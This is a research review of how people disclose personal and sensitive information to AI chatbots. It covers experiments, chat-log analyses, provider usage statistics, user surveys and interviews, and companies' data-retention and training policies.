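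In *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) report a randomised experiment on privacy controls in chatbot interviews, which they describe as the first study of its kind. A chatbot interviewed 188 people in the United States about using AI in job interviews, including whether they had hidden it. One group's transcripts went straight to the researchers. A second group could freely edit their transcripts first. A third could edit with the help of an AI tool that underlined identifying details, such as names, employers, places and dates, and offered to replace each with a placeholder or something vaguer. Both editing groups knew in advance that they could edit.

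The tool reduced the number of identifying details in the final transcripts. The third group's transcripts contained 0.107 per message, against 0.259 with free editing and 0.247 with no editing. Users of the tool removed about 41% of their details, and the researchers found no significant loss in the quality of the answers. People who could edit freely fixed typos, changed answers and added explanations, and ended up with 2.6% more identifying details than before. The quarter of people who had disclosed the most details removed 36% of them, while the quarter who had disclosed the fewest removed 62%.

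The same figures allow a rough check on whether people disclosed more when they were promised a chance to edit. Judging from the final counts, the free-editing group must have started at about 0.25 details per message, practically the same as the group with no editing, and the group with the AI tool at about 0.18. This shows no sign of the effect that Brandimarte and her colleagues found. If anything, people who knew that software would scan their words for sensitive details were more careful from the beginning, although the gap could also be due to chance differences between the groups. Identifying details are also not the same as intimate ones, since someone can remove an employer's name and still leave in a lie they told there.

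The experiment also can't show how a change in perceived privacy would affect people's behavior. The controls changed what participants did, but they reported a similar sense of control over their privacy, and similar confidence in disclosing, whichever version they had.

Warnings during a chat have been tested less rigorously. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, built a copy of ChatGPT's interface with a panel that opened when a user tried to send a message containing names, addresses, phone numbers or similar details. The panel offered to delete or blur the details or replace them with fake ones, and had shortcuts to the settings for memory and model training. Ten computer science students used the copy without the panel and then, a few days later, with it. They concentrated on the task and showed little concern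 for privacy in the first session, but when they had the panel they thought about what to protect and took more steps to protect it.

The students always used the panel second, so practice may explain some of the change, and ten students are too few for a statistical estimate. The researchers had planted sensitive details in emails and documents and asked the students to treat them as real, so the students were not disclosing their own secrets. This is closer to handling a colleague's file than to telling a chatbot about a fear. A panel that looks for phone numbers would also have nothing to flag in a message about headaches.

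A second study by Lee's group bears more closely on what happens when a new reader appears. After several weeks with the chatbot, the 47 participants met a mental health professional through it and could choose to share what they had written. They could edit it first, and some did. Their later disclosures to the chatbot stayed about as deep as before. However, the study had no comparison group without a clinician. The new reader was also someone whose job was to help the participants, and the researchers had asked permission to share. A notice saying "our staff may review this conversation" offers users neither reassurance.

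### Why the results clash

Much of the disagreement disappears once one looks at what each machine was up against and what the researchers counted.

| Experiment | The alternative to the machine | What counted as disclosure | Who got more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas and colleagues (2014) | An animated figure with a hidden human operator | Fear of disclosing, openness of answers | Machine |
| *Digital Confessions* | A human chat partner | Self-rated intimacy | Neither |
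| Kleinert and colleagues, second study | The same answers with a human label | Length of replies; share of personal words | Human on length, neither on share |
| Warren-Smith and colleagues | The same bot under a human name | Number of words; emotional tone | Human on words, machine on emotion |
| Alsaad and colleagues | A doctor in the room, in imagination | Stated willingness | Human |

What people say they would disclose may be a poor guide to what they type, as the privacy paradox suggests. Someone imagining a consultation has time to consider that a sensible person would tell the doctor, while someone in the middle of a chat is answering the last question.

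The stakes differ too. Someone who admits to hearing voices may get treatment from a doctor, but a chatbot cannot prescribe anything. In terms of the privacy calculus, a human listener raises the benefit of telling and a machine lowers the embarrassment. The benefit probably matters more for a dangerous symptom, while the lower embarrassment might matter more for something merely shameful that the person only wants to tell someone. No experiment described here varied the stakes while holding the listener constant, so this is a guess, though a fairly natural one.

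The effect of novelty is harder to judge. A talking figure that asked about their health was new to Lucas's participants, but chatbots are now common. Familiarity could make people more relaxed or more aware of chatbots' mistakes. Kleinert and colleagues ran their two studies at the same time, in spring 2024, so that changing attitudes to AI would not distort the comparison. The model they used is now several generations old.

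Experimenters assign people to a listener, while people outside the laboratory choose one. An average difference of zero could hide one group who tell a machine far more and another who tell it far less, and the first group's disclosures are the ones that end up on the provider's servers. Kleinert and colleagues also excluded anyone with mental health problems or in psychological treatment, which is a reasonable precaution when a study deceives people but removes many of those with the most to confide. All these designs also compare one listener with another, whereas for the man whose wife is asleep in the next room, the alternative to the chatbot is to tell nobody until morning, or at all.

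Under university ethics rules, participants normally start by reading a consent form that explains how the researchers will protect their answers. Alsaad and colleagues, for instance, told everyone about the measures for confidentiality and anonymity. Both the machine group and the human group therefore begin with a promise that no consumer chatbot makes in the same form. If fear of exposure holds people back, the consent form has already removed much of it, and the experiment will understate the importance of privacy.

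After people in Li and colleagues' editing experiment revised their transcripts, the researchers asked to keep the unedited originals as well, and made clear that refusing would not affect their pay. All 122 people in the two editing groups agreed, including those who had just removed their employers' names.

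## Chat logs: what people actually disclose

Chat logs avoid the artificial setting of an experiment, but providers hold nearly all of them. Outside researchers have obtained logs by offering a free chatbot in return for permission to record, collecting conversations that users had published as links, or paying people to donate their histories. All these collections were far too large to read, so the researchers used software to label the chats, and the results depend heavily on what they set it to look for.

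### Free access in return for the record

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) uses WildChat, a collection of one million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. WildChat's creators collected them through a free online chatbot that anyone could use without an account if they agreed to have their conversations recorded and shared.

Mireshghallah and her colleagues sampled 5,000 English conversations, no more than one per internet address. They used a commercial Microsoft detector to search for personally identifiable information, such as names, email addresses and phone numbers, and GPT-4 to search for sensitive topics from a list they had drawn up. The detector flagged something in over 70% of the users' queries, and GPT-4 found a sensitive topic, such as sexual preferences or drug use, in almost 15%.

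The 70% figure is a poor measure of how much people confide in chatbots. Most of the flagged details were names of people and organisations. WildChat users often asked for stories, and the detector could not tell a user's sister from a fictional character. It also missed many disclosures that include no name or address, such as feeling lonely because one's parents are divorcing.

GPT-4's labels come closer to what people confide, although the list of topics was broad enough to include homework and fan fiction. The researchers checked 20 conversations per topic by hand and found that the labels were right 87% of the time on average. They checked only conversations that GPT-4 had labelled, so the 87% doesn't show how many it missed.

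People also revealed personal details during routine tasks. The detector found them in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code. Users who wanted help with a reply often pasted in private emails and text messages word for word, so the logs also contain other people's private information.

WildChat probably overrepresents sexual content and underrepresents illness, grief and debt. Its users had just agreed to let researchers publish their words, which gave them a reason to hold back real confessions. Health came up in only 4.1% of the conversations. The site also needed no account, and Mireshghallah and colleagues suspect that some people used it for erotic stories and rule-breaking requests that might have got them banned by OpenAI.

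### Conversations shared by link

ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot let users create a public link to a conversation, and by 2025 search engines had indexed many of these links. For *Chatbot Confessions* (2026), Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues collected over 100,000 of the conversations in August 2025. They kept only the users' words, replaced email addresses, phone numbers and similar details with placeholders, and used a language model on their own computer to search for 12 categories of private data.

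The researchers found private data in 8,131 of 100,342 conversations, or 8.1%. Locations made up 39% of the findings, and personal details such as names and jobs made up 25%. There were 327 findings about health, roughly one for every 300 conversations. The researchers did not look for religion, political opinions or sexual orientation because software cannot judge them reliably. The model used to detect private data agreed with expert annotators 77.5% of the time on a test set, so the 8.1% figure is rough.

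The rate also varied widely by company. The researchers found private data in about 7% of ChatGPT conversations, 10% of Gemini conversations and 37% of Copilot conversations. Copilot's rate may be higher because its users share more work documents, but nobody has established the reason. ChatGPT supplied 87% of the sample, so the overall figure mostly describes ChatGPT.

Long conversations, those over 15,000 characters, contained private data 2.5 times as often as short ones, and 60% of the disclosures in them came in the last quarter. Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that users become less cautious as they go on, which would fit Altman and Taylor's idea that people disclose more intimate things as they get to know each other. But most of the private data was names, addresses and similar details, so the timing may instead reflect the task, since a person drafting a letter may supply those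 details only when it is nearly finished.

The Washington Post analysed 47,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations that users had shared by link and the Internet Archive had preserved, according to the extract in beSpacific's *We analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. Here’s what people really use it for*. About 10% appeared to show people talking to the chatbot about emotions, a category that included asking the chatbot about its own feelings or calling it "babe". Drwebdomain.blog (2025) quotes the newspaper as reporting that the conversations contained more than 550 different email addresses.

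The Post's journalists labelled 500 conversations by hand and used AI to label 2,000. In a sample of 500, chance would move a figure of 10% by less than three points, so sampling error is a minor worry. Users' choice of which chats to share is a bigger one. Mollaeefar and colleagues argue that this makes their own figure a lower bound. They are surely right about secrets, because someone who has confessed to an affair has little reason to share the chat. This is less clear for emotional talk in general, because people also share conversations that are funny, strange or moving, which may be more common among shared links than in ordinary use.

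### Donated histories

A complete history avoids this problem because the donor does not pick out individual chats. By February 2026, 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan had given researchers full ChatGPT histories that were long enough to analyse. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) used a language model to label all 1.24 million messages in the wider pool of donations. The model found personal information in 34.5% of the messages.

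Most of this was fairly mild. A quarter of the flagged messages concerned jobs or education, and nearly a fifth concerned habits and lifestyle. Combining the published percentages gives shares of all messages:

| Subject | Share of flagged messages | Share of all messages |
|---|---|---|
| Mood, personality and state of mind | 11.6% | 4.0% |
| Wealth and salary | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| Physical health | 3.9% | 1.3% |
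| Sex and dating | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Mental health | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Criminal records | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Half of the users had disclosed something personal within the first 14% of their history. Disclosure then continued at a fairly steady rate, with 52% of the average user's flagged messages falling in the first half of their history. This counts against the prediction that people start with small talk and open up over time, at least in how much they disclose. The researchers did not rate how intimate each message was, so people may still have moved on to more serious subjects.

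Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, used the same donated chat logs to study health, so their results are not an independent check. They found personal health information in about 21% of 179,057 conversations. Much of this was an age or occupation mentioned alongside a fitness question. Stigmatised subjects, such as mental illness, sexually transmitted infections and drug use, were the main concern in about 1.7% of all conversations. Two of the researchers reviewed 200 of the labels and judged 94% correct.

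The researchers also examined 7,051 notes that ChatGPT's memory feature had saved. Only 4.6% followed a message in which the user seemed to ask ChatGPT to remember something. One note, whose details the researchers altered, recorded that the user was in outpatient treatment for opioid addiction. The researchers' model labelled 41% of the notes as health disclosures but scored 82% as posing no privacy risk. These figures are hard to reconcile, probably because the model counted many plain facts about age and work as health information. OpenAI has since redesigned the feature.

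For *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) recruited 766 adults in the United States, Britain and Canada, who donated their ChatGPT histories and filled in a standard questionnaire on recent symptoms of depression. A model labelled 8.9% of the conversations as about health and 3.5% as about mental health.

The 195 people with at least moderate symptoms devoted an average of 5.7% of their conversations to mental health, compared with 3.1% for everyone else. They also had 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for everyone else. The researchers cannot say why, though loneliness, insomnia, or shift work could each explain it. They describe their labels as exploratory and unvalidated, so the differences between the two groups are more reliable than the exact percentages.

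Donated chat histories probably understate the most serious disclosures. Both groups of donors came from paid online panels and knew that researchers would process their chats. Anyone with a lot to hide could refuse to donate or delete conversations first.

### What the providers count

Only a provider can sample conversations across its whole service. *What ChatGPT Users Want* summarises a 2025 study of 1.58 million ChatGPT messages by OpenAI and outside economists. According to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, users asked for information or advice in 49% of the messages, wanted ChatGPT to do a task in 40%, and were "expressing" in 11%, which means sharing views or feelings without wanting either. Games and role play, including treating ChatGPT as a girlfriend, made up 0.4%, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* (2025).

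These categories do not measure intimacy. If the man with the headaches asked whether he should worry, his message would count as asking, just like a question about train times. The share of messages that confide something could therefore be higher or lower than 11%.

OpenAI now updates this work regularly, and its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) describes a steady fall in the share of work messages on consumer accounts between July 2024 and December 2025. OpenAI (2026) said it excludes users who give their age as under 18 and those who have opted out of having their chats used for training. Both exclusions could hide disclosures, because many teenagers ask chatbots for mental health advice and some people may opt out of training because they want to discuss an illness.

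Estimates of how often people discuss health with chatbots depend on whether messages or people are counted, as much as on the definition used. OpenAI reported that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health care, including insurance and bills, according to Medical Economics' *40 million people now use ChatGPT daily for health questions* (2026). In the same data, about a quarter of weekly users asked about health care in a given week, as EMARKETER's *1 in 4 regular ChatGPT users submit prompts about healthcare weekly* reports. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, by Tran, Lu and colleagues, 47% of the 300 American users surveyed said they discussed health with ChatGPT. All three figures can be true, because a person who asks one health question among twenty others adds little to the first figure but counts fully in the other two.

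Anthropic, which makes Claude, studied personal conversations more directly in 2025. It defined "affective" conversations as those in which people talk to Claude out of emotional or psychological need, such as for counselling, companionship or relationship advice. These made up 2.9% of the total, and companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5%, according to findings quoted in Continuing Ed Update's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025).

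Anthropic's newer study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), found that people sought such guidance in about 6% of conversations. The company's researchers took a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from different users, and counted those in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health accounted for 27% of these, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and money for 11%. The new definition includes decisions about jobs and savings, so the rise from 2.9% to 6% does not show that confiding doubled in a year. The definition also excludes requests for facts, so a person who described frightening symptoms and asked only what they meant might not count.

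Anthropic (2026) found in June that personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people turned more to emotional support and medical questions.

Outside researchers cannot reread the chats behind any of these figures or rerun either company's classifiers on the same sample. Anthropic staff checked a small number of labels by hand, using conversations that users had sent in as feedback. The companies' definitions probably miss intimate details that people mention during practical tasks, which would make the shares too low. The companies also have mixed incentives, since a provider looks useful if many people bring it health questions but looks worse if many depend on it emotionally.

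### From a small share to a large number

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users then, so The Decoder calculated that this was 1.2 million people a week. By November 2026, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Sacra.

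| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users (October 2025) | With 800 million users (October 2025) | With 1.2 billion users (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |

The last column assumes the shares have not changed since 2025, although ChatGPT has since gained 400 million users and OpenAI has replaced its models. The rows overlap, so they cannot be added together, and the user counts may include some people twice.

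False alarms are a bigger difficulty, which OpenAI acknowledges by comparing its task to testing for a rare disease. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 million of the 1.2 billion users are planning suicide, and that the software catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. It would flag 2.1 million people, 1.2 million of them by mistake. If OpenAI's 0.15% is based on a raw count of flags, it could be far too high. It could also be too low, because it covers only explicit signs, and many people hint at suicidal thoughts without stating them.

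It is also hard to estimate a yearly total from a weekly figure. At 1.8 million people a week, the yearly total would be between 1.8 million, if the same people came back every week, and about 94 million, if they were different people each week. It would be closer to the lower figure if suicidal crises tend to last or return.

Even if nine in ten of the flags were wrong, 180,000 people a week would still be telling ChatGPT that they might kill themselves. The exact percentage matters a lot for planning a crisis service, but much less for deciding whether providers hold many such records.

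### Whether they would have told a person

Chat logs lack the comparison group that the experiments had. Kleinert and colleagues could compare what people told an "AI" with what others told a "human" in the same conversation. Logs record only what people told the chatbot, so they cannot show that the same person would have told a friend or a doctor less. Collecting more logs would not solve this problem.

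Sehgal and colleagues cannot tell whether their donors used ChatGPT instead of talking to other people or in addition to it. Anthropic found that 22% of those asking for guidance mentioned another source of support, such as family, friends or a professional. That is a minimum, because people have no particular reason to tell Claude whom else they have asked. Others said they had come to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional. These people might otherwise have asked nobody.

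Researchers could narrow the gap in what chat logs show by asking people who donated their chats about a sample of them, including whom else they had told about each one and whom they had imagined on the other end. Mireshghallah and colleagues could not tell from WildChat whether users thought they were addressing the program, the company behind it or the researchers recording them.

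## Surveys and interviews: what users believe

Researchers have asked people who they imagine reading their chats, because chat logs cannot show this. In a 2025 survey, Tran and colleagues asked 300 American ChatGPT users to rate statements from 0 (strong disagreement) to 100 (strong agreement), with 50 as neutral. The statement "My chats with bots like ChatGPT will stay private" averaged 40.0, so respondents, on average, mildly doubted it.

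Answers varied widely around that average, with a standard deviation of 27.6. If they roughly followed a bell curve, about 36% of respondents scored the statement above 50, which suggests they leaned towards thinking that their chats would stay private.

In *From Awareness to Practice* (2026), Gumusel, Yan and Otenen asked 267 chatbot users in the United States to rate similar statements on a five-point scale. The table converts the average ratings to the 0–100 scale.

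| Statement | Survey | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| "I have privacy concerns about my conversations with ChatGPT" | Tran and colleagues | 63.6 |
| "My chats with bots like ChatGPT will stay private" | Tran and colleagues | 40.0 |
| "I review the privacy policy or terms of service provided by LLM chatbots" | Gumusel and colleagues | 34.5 |
| The respondent feels well informed about how chatbots handle data | Gumusel and colleagues | 32.5 |
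| The respondent is confident that chatbots handle personal data securely and responsibly | Gumusel and colleagues | 24.5 |

Neither sample is nationally representative. Gumusel and colleagues recruited through social media and friends of friends. Three-fifths of their respondents were under 35, and most had a university degree. These respondents may be more suspicious of technology companies than the average user, or more used to being asked about them.

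Tran and colleagues also had respondents sort 14 kinds of personal information by sensitivity. About 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. They rated chats as more sensitive than emails or social media posts, less sensitive than texts and phone calls, and about as sensitive as browsing history. The last result is somewhat at odds with Christakis's argument that chats reveal far more than searches do. But 96% of the respondents used ChatGPT to search for information, and many may have had those searches in mind when they answered.

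### Who may see the chats

Tran and colleagues based the main part of their survey on Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. Each respondent read 30 short scenarios in which someone else received their ChatGPT conversations. A computer filled in seven details at random: the recipient, its location, its purpose, which conversations it received, whether the user had consented, whether the chats were anonymous, and whether software had removed personal details. Respondents rated how appropriate and how worrying each scenario was.

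Only consent, anonymity and the removal of personal details made a detectable difference to how appropriate people rated the sharing of chats. With all three safeguards in place and a US hospital receiving the chats, the estimated rating was only 41 out of 100. Removing all three lowered it by about 7.5 points. Replacing the hospital with an insurance company changed it by a third of a point.

This result is surprising under Nissenbaum's theory, which implies that the recipient should matter a great deal. The researchers suggest that people may object to any sharing of their chats, or that the survey left out the distinctions they care about. Respondents may also have tired and read less carefully, since the survey had thirty nearly identical paragraphs.

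The same respondents did distinguish between settings when the questions were more direct. They were fairly willing to let a chatbot use their chat history to personalise its answers (62.9), but not to let anyone use it to make their social media posts more popular (26.6). They were unwilling to give a chatbot their email in return for better answers (16.6). So they seem to accept a chatbot that remembers what they told it, and to object when information crosses from one part of their lives to another, which is much closer to what Nissenbaum would expect.

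### What people hold back

When Gumusel and colleagues asked which information people would hesitate to give a chatbot, 94.8% picked credit card numbers, 82.8% phone numbers and 70.0% medical information. Only 28.8% picked income, and 18.7% sexual orientation. Many people would thus guard their phone number more closely than their sexual orientation, which some may not have told their families. They appear to worry more about fraud and being identified than about embarrassment.

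Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 US adults who used general chatbots for mental health support. They found that people undervalue emotional disclosures compared with financial details or their location, a pattern they call "intangible vulnerability". One man had talked to the chatbot about his weight and how he saw himself, which he did not want to burden his wife with. He said hacking would alarm him mainly if it exposed a credit card or his children's school.

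About half of the people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed tried to protect themselves, mostly by leaving out names and dates. One woman asked the chatbot for a story about a 65-year-old woman in a book and then discussed her own troubles as if they were the character's. Among the 15 companion-chatbot users whom Chiu and Foote interviewed in early 2025, four used fake names and four withheld photographs. One of them thought it was fine to share any text because nobody could trace it back to her, but that a face could identify her.

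In *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users* (2024), Ive, Yadav and colleagues questioned 41 people at a British university, most of them from computer science. Thirty-seven named something they did to protect their privacy online, such as using complex passwords or private browsing. But 12 took no precautions with chatbots, and nine of them were under thirty. The most common precaution with chatbots, which 11 people mentioned, was again to leave out identifying details.

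A false name protects a user if a stranger reads the text on its own, but it gives much less protection against the provider, which also has the account details and the log.

### Mistaken beliefs about the law

Seven of the 21 people in Kwesi and colleagues' study assumed that HIPAA (the US health privacy law) or similar rules covered what they told a chatbot. One man reasoned that a chatbot with a database of research must also have the relevant laws and procedures. A woman who had signed confidentiality papers with therapists supposed that the terms she had accepted for ChatGPT included something similar.

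Both were wrong, since HIPAA does not cover what people tell a general chatbot. A third participant said he would expect chatbots to follow the same laws as counsellors because the information is just as sensitive. He may have been mistaken about the law or giving his opinion of what it should be, and it is not always clear from interviews which a participant means.

It is hard to say how common the belief is. Even if these 21 people had been a random sample of Americans who use chatbots in this way, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 55%. They were in fact volunteers from an online panel, whom the researchers interviewed in August and September 2024. The study is good evidence that some people make this mistake, and that their reasons for it sound sensible.

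Participants' beliefs were more often vague than wrong. Seventeen of the 21 had only a rough idea of how companies stored or used their chats, and 13 had never read a privacy policy. One imagined a single big database that the system constantly learned from. Another thought researchers had access to the chats and used them "somewhere else".

*What Users Ask, Policies Miss* (2026) compares 4,994 privacy concerns from 1,531 Reddit threads about five chatbot providers with the companies' policies. The researchers sort problems on the user's side into lack of awareness and explicit distrust. A clearer policy might help with lack of awareness, but it would do little for users who don't believe the policy.

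### Concern and conduct

Among Tran and colleagues' respondents, 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT, 35% their finances and 27% their mental health. Since 82% called chats sensitive, at least 29% must have discussed their health despite considering chats sensitive, which is another example of the privacy paradox. In a well-known 2017 demonstration, Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker found that students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who said they cared about privacy gave away their friends' email addresses for a free pizza.

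In *Prevalence Overshadows Concerns* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues report that people in China would accept uses of their health data that contradicted their knowledge and worries about privacy. The researchers built a medical chatbot on GPT-3.5 and let 846 people ask it up to ten questions before filling in a questionnaire. Afterwards, 77.3% were inclined to use such a service, and 72.9% said they would adopt its advice. The researchers call the contradiction an "illusion" and think the popularity of chatbots makes people curious enough to set their concerns aside. But everyone had just tried the chatbot, so a pleasant first experience may explain some of the enthusiasm.

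*PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) used the answers of 1,000 people from five studies, including those by Tran and Liu and their colleagues. It gave nine language models a description of each person and had them predict that person's answers about sharing data. The person's stated attitudes to privacy were often not the most useful part of the description, but this may reflect the models' weakness, since the best one was right only 40.4% of the time. The models were also predicting questionnaire answers, whereas the privacy paradox concerns what people actually do.

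The law professor Daniel Solove rejects the privacy paradox in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021). He argues that people state a general value when they say privacy matters to them, but judge one risk in one situation when they disclose a particular fact, so their disclosures don't show how much they value privacy overall. He adds that managing your privacy with every company that holds your data is an endless task, so failing at it doesn't show indifference.

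Solove's argument fits much of this evidence. Patients consider what they tell a doctor sensitive and tell the doctor anyway, so people can consistently rate chats as sensitive and discuss their health in them. The lists of what people would withhold show that they distinguish between particular facts. Concern also seems to restrain them somewhat. *Decoding user disclosure intentions in generative AI* (Niu and Mazhar, 2026) surveyed 1,034 users in China and found that those with more privacy concerns had less intention to disclose, while those with more trust had more. Answers to a single questionnaire tend to agree with each other, and people may not act on their intentions, but a strong privacy paradox would produce the opposite result.

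Ive and colleagues asked people everyday questions, about things like a pet or their morning routine, both on a form and through a chatbot. People gave the chatbot fuller answers, and some participants with expert knowledge of privacy were among the least guarded. These experts may have relaxed because they understood the researchers' promise to store the conversations locally, keep them from outside AI companies and anonymise them.

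#### Ignorance

In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that participants who knew a lot about how companies handle data did not reliably worry more or protect themselves more. They interviewed 18 US adults who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a week, and over six months some also kept a four-week diary or joined a focus group. The finding is some evidence against the idea that people confide in chatbots because they do not know what happens to their chats.

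Eighteen people are too few to rule out a moderate link, but the interviews suggest why it might be weak. Several well-informed participants acted on what they knew. Some chose Claude over ChatGPT because they thought its privacy protections were better, and others used temporary chats or a service that needed no account. All of these steps depended on what the companies offered, and none let users check what happened to their chats. Ignorance explains the belief that HIPAA protects these chats, but it doesn't explain as well why people confide when they expect the company to keep what they write.

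#### Resignation

Some people know or suspect that their chats aren't private but think resisting is pointless. Five of the 21 participants in Kwesi and colleagues' study took this view, one of whom said "I can't stop it anyway". One of Chiu and Foote's participants was sure the provider kept a copy of anything a user deleted. In Vecchione and colleagues' study, a participant who assumed companies would use her data regardless concluded, "let me use it for my advantage".

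Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper had described the same attitude among shoppers in *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015). In their US survey, 58% both wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online and had accepted that they had little. Resignation explains why learning more about data collection may not make people more cautious, since doing so can make the collection seem more inevitable. Not everyone is resigned. In Gumusel and colleagues' survey, 41% said they were likely to review or adjust their privacy settings after a chat, although people often overestimate how diligent they will be.

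#### A trade made for lack of care

Ten of Kwesi and colleagues' participants described professional help as too expensive or otherwise out of reach. One, a student with a part-time job, wanted a counsellor but could not afford one. Another, a transgender woman in a rural area, had no friends and few therapists nearby. Seven participants accepted that sharing might harm them later but thought the relief was worth it.

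Vecchione and colleagues heard similar accounts. One participant could not afford $200 for therapy, or even the reduced rate offered by the online service BetterHelp. The researchers conclude that people have a "deficit of options" more than a deficit of information, so telling them about the risks will change little. They acknowledge that they began the study believing existing AI governance was inadequate, which may have influenced their conclusions, but their participants' accounts of cost and waiting lists are specific and plausible.

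Money is only part of the reason people confide in chatbots. Some participants had a therapist or close friends but still took certain worries to the chatbot, because they felt ashamed or did not want to be the friend who always has problems. In the privacy calculus, they are avoiding the social cost S, which cheaper therapy would not remove.

Someone who accepts the risk because she believes HIPAA applies has made a reasonable decision based on a false premise. Both interview studies also recruited only people who already used chatbots for support, so they can explain why these users used chatbots despite the risk, but not how many others stayed away because of privacy worries.

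On balance, the evidence suggests that users are trading privacy for something they want, often because they lack a good alternative, rather than contradicting themselves. Many have only a rough idea of how much privacy they are giving up. The term "privacy paradox" fairly describes the pattern in the survey figures but does not explain it.

### Privacy from people one knows

The survey statement that chats "will stay private" does not specify from whom. Someone might disagree because of OpenAI's staff, a hacker or a husband who knows the password. In interviews, people can explain what they mean, and they often distinguish the chatbot they confide in from the company that runs it.

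One of Chiu and Foote's participants thought Replika, her companion chatbot, was better at keeping secrets than humans, because there was "no risk at all of someone like her telling somebody". Another said their privacy worries were mostly about the company behind the chatbot. Several were more afraid of the company losing their conversations than of it keeping too many, because those conversations made up their relationship with the chatbot. Participants tended to be more guarded with ChatGPT than with their companion, which felt more like a person, though a company stores the chats in both cases.

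For *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, Ramirez, Barnas and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Americans aged 14 to 18 who had recently hurt themselves on purpose. Fifteen had been in therapy at some point. Several said they held back with professionals because a therapist might have to tell their parents, and one had lied about self-injury on every mental health questionnaire. They found ChatGPT easier to talk to, and one explained that "you know it's not human". The study's ethics board allowed interviews with minors without a parent's consent, because many had not told their parents about their self-injury and could not otherwise have taken part.

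For these teenagers, a therapist's duty of confidentiality may not keep what they say from their parents, the people they are hiding it from. A teenager who chooses the chatbot may have understood this.

Larger surveys confirm that many young people confide in AI, though estimates vary with the question. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that studies children's use of media, reports that 86% of children use AI and that more than a third of those users, or at least 29% of all children, have discussed feelings or personal problems with it. More than half of the users had asked about their health or body. The sample was 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17, who answered online in March 2026 (SSRS, *The Common Sense Media Census*, 2026). Pew Research Center (2026) found that only 12% of those aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Pew ran its survey about six months earlier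 and asked a narrower question, since a child can discuss a problem with a chatbot without thinking of it as support. SSRS also invited the children through their parents, which may have discouraged some from admitting what they had asked.

Many users do not believe their chats are private from companies. They confide anyway because they mainly want privacy from people they know, and a chatbot gives them that. Further reasons to distrust the provider may change their behaviour less than one might expect, unless they come to think a parent, partner or employer could see their chats. By contrast, the minority who believe health-privacy law protects them are relying on a protection from institutions, and they do not have it.

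## What providers say they do with chats

Few users compare what they believe about their chats with what the companies have put in writing, but two studies have examined much of this material. Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined the privacy policies of six US developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Christakis audited the personal plans of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, using documents he collected between 1 and 23 February 2026. He looked beyond the privacy policies because they often omit the details that affect users most.

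Lawyers tend to draft the permissions in these documents broadly, so a company may use only some of them, or use one far more than its wording suggests. The documents go out of date quickly, so the table gives the date of each company's terms. The terms for Claude, Grok and DeepSeek come from Christakis's study, and those for ChatGPT and Gemini come from the companies' own later pages.

| Chatbot and date of terms | Training on new chats | How long chats last | Who may read them | Temporary chats |
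|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November–December 2026 | On by default; users can turn it off and keep their history | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them, with exceptions | Staff and contractors, for abuse, support, legal matters and model improvement | Up to 30 days; no training |
| Gemini, May 2026 | On while "Keep Activity" is on; turning that off also ends saved history | 18 months unless the user changes it; up to 3 years once a reviewer has read them | Staff and contractors, for improvement and safety | 72 hours; no training |
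| Claude, February 2026 | On by default; users can turn it off | Up to 5 years in back-end systems with training on, 30 days with it off; up to 2 years if flagged | Human reviewers, for safety and, depending on settings, improvement | Not in history; no training |
| Grok, February 2026 | On by default; users can turn it off | About 30 days after the user deletes them | "Authorized personnel", for improvement, misuse and legal duties | About 30 days; no training |
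| DeepSeek, February 2026 | Allowed; users have a right to opt out but no clear path | No clear period for reviewed chats | Authorised personnel, when necessary | None noted |

Google updated its Gemini notice again on 26 October 2026, and the other companies may have changed their terms since February too.

### Training and the limits of opting out

All six developers that King and colleagues studied train their models on consumer chats by default. Christakis found the same for the major chatbots in his sample, although DeepSeek's documents do not make its default clear. Anthropic was the last to change. Until September 2025, it trained on consumer chats only if a user sent feedback, and some people chose Claude for that reason.

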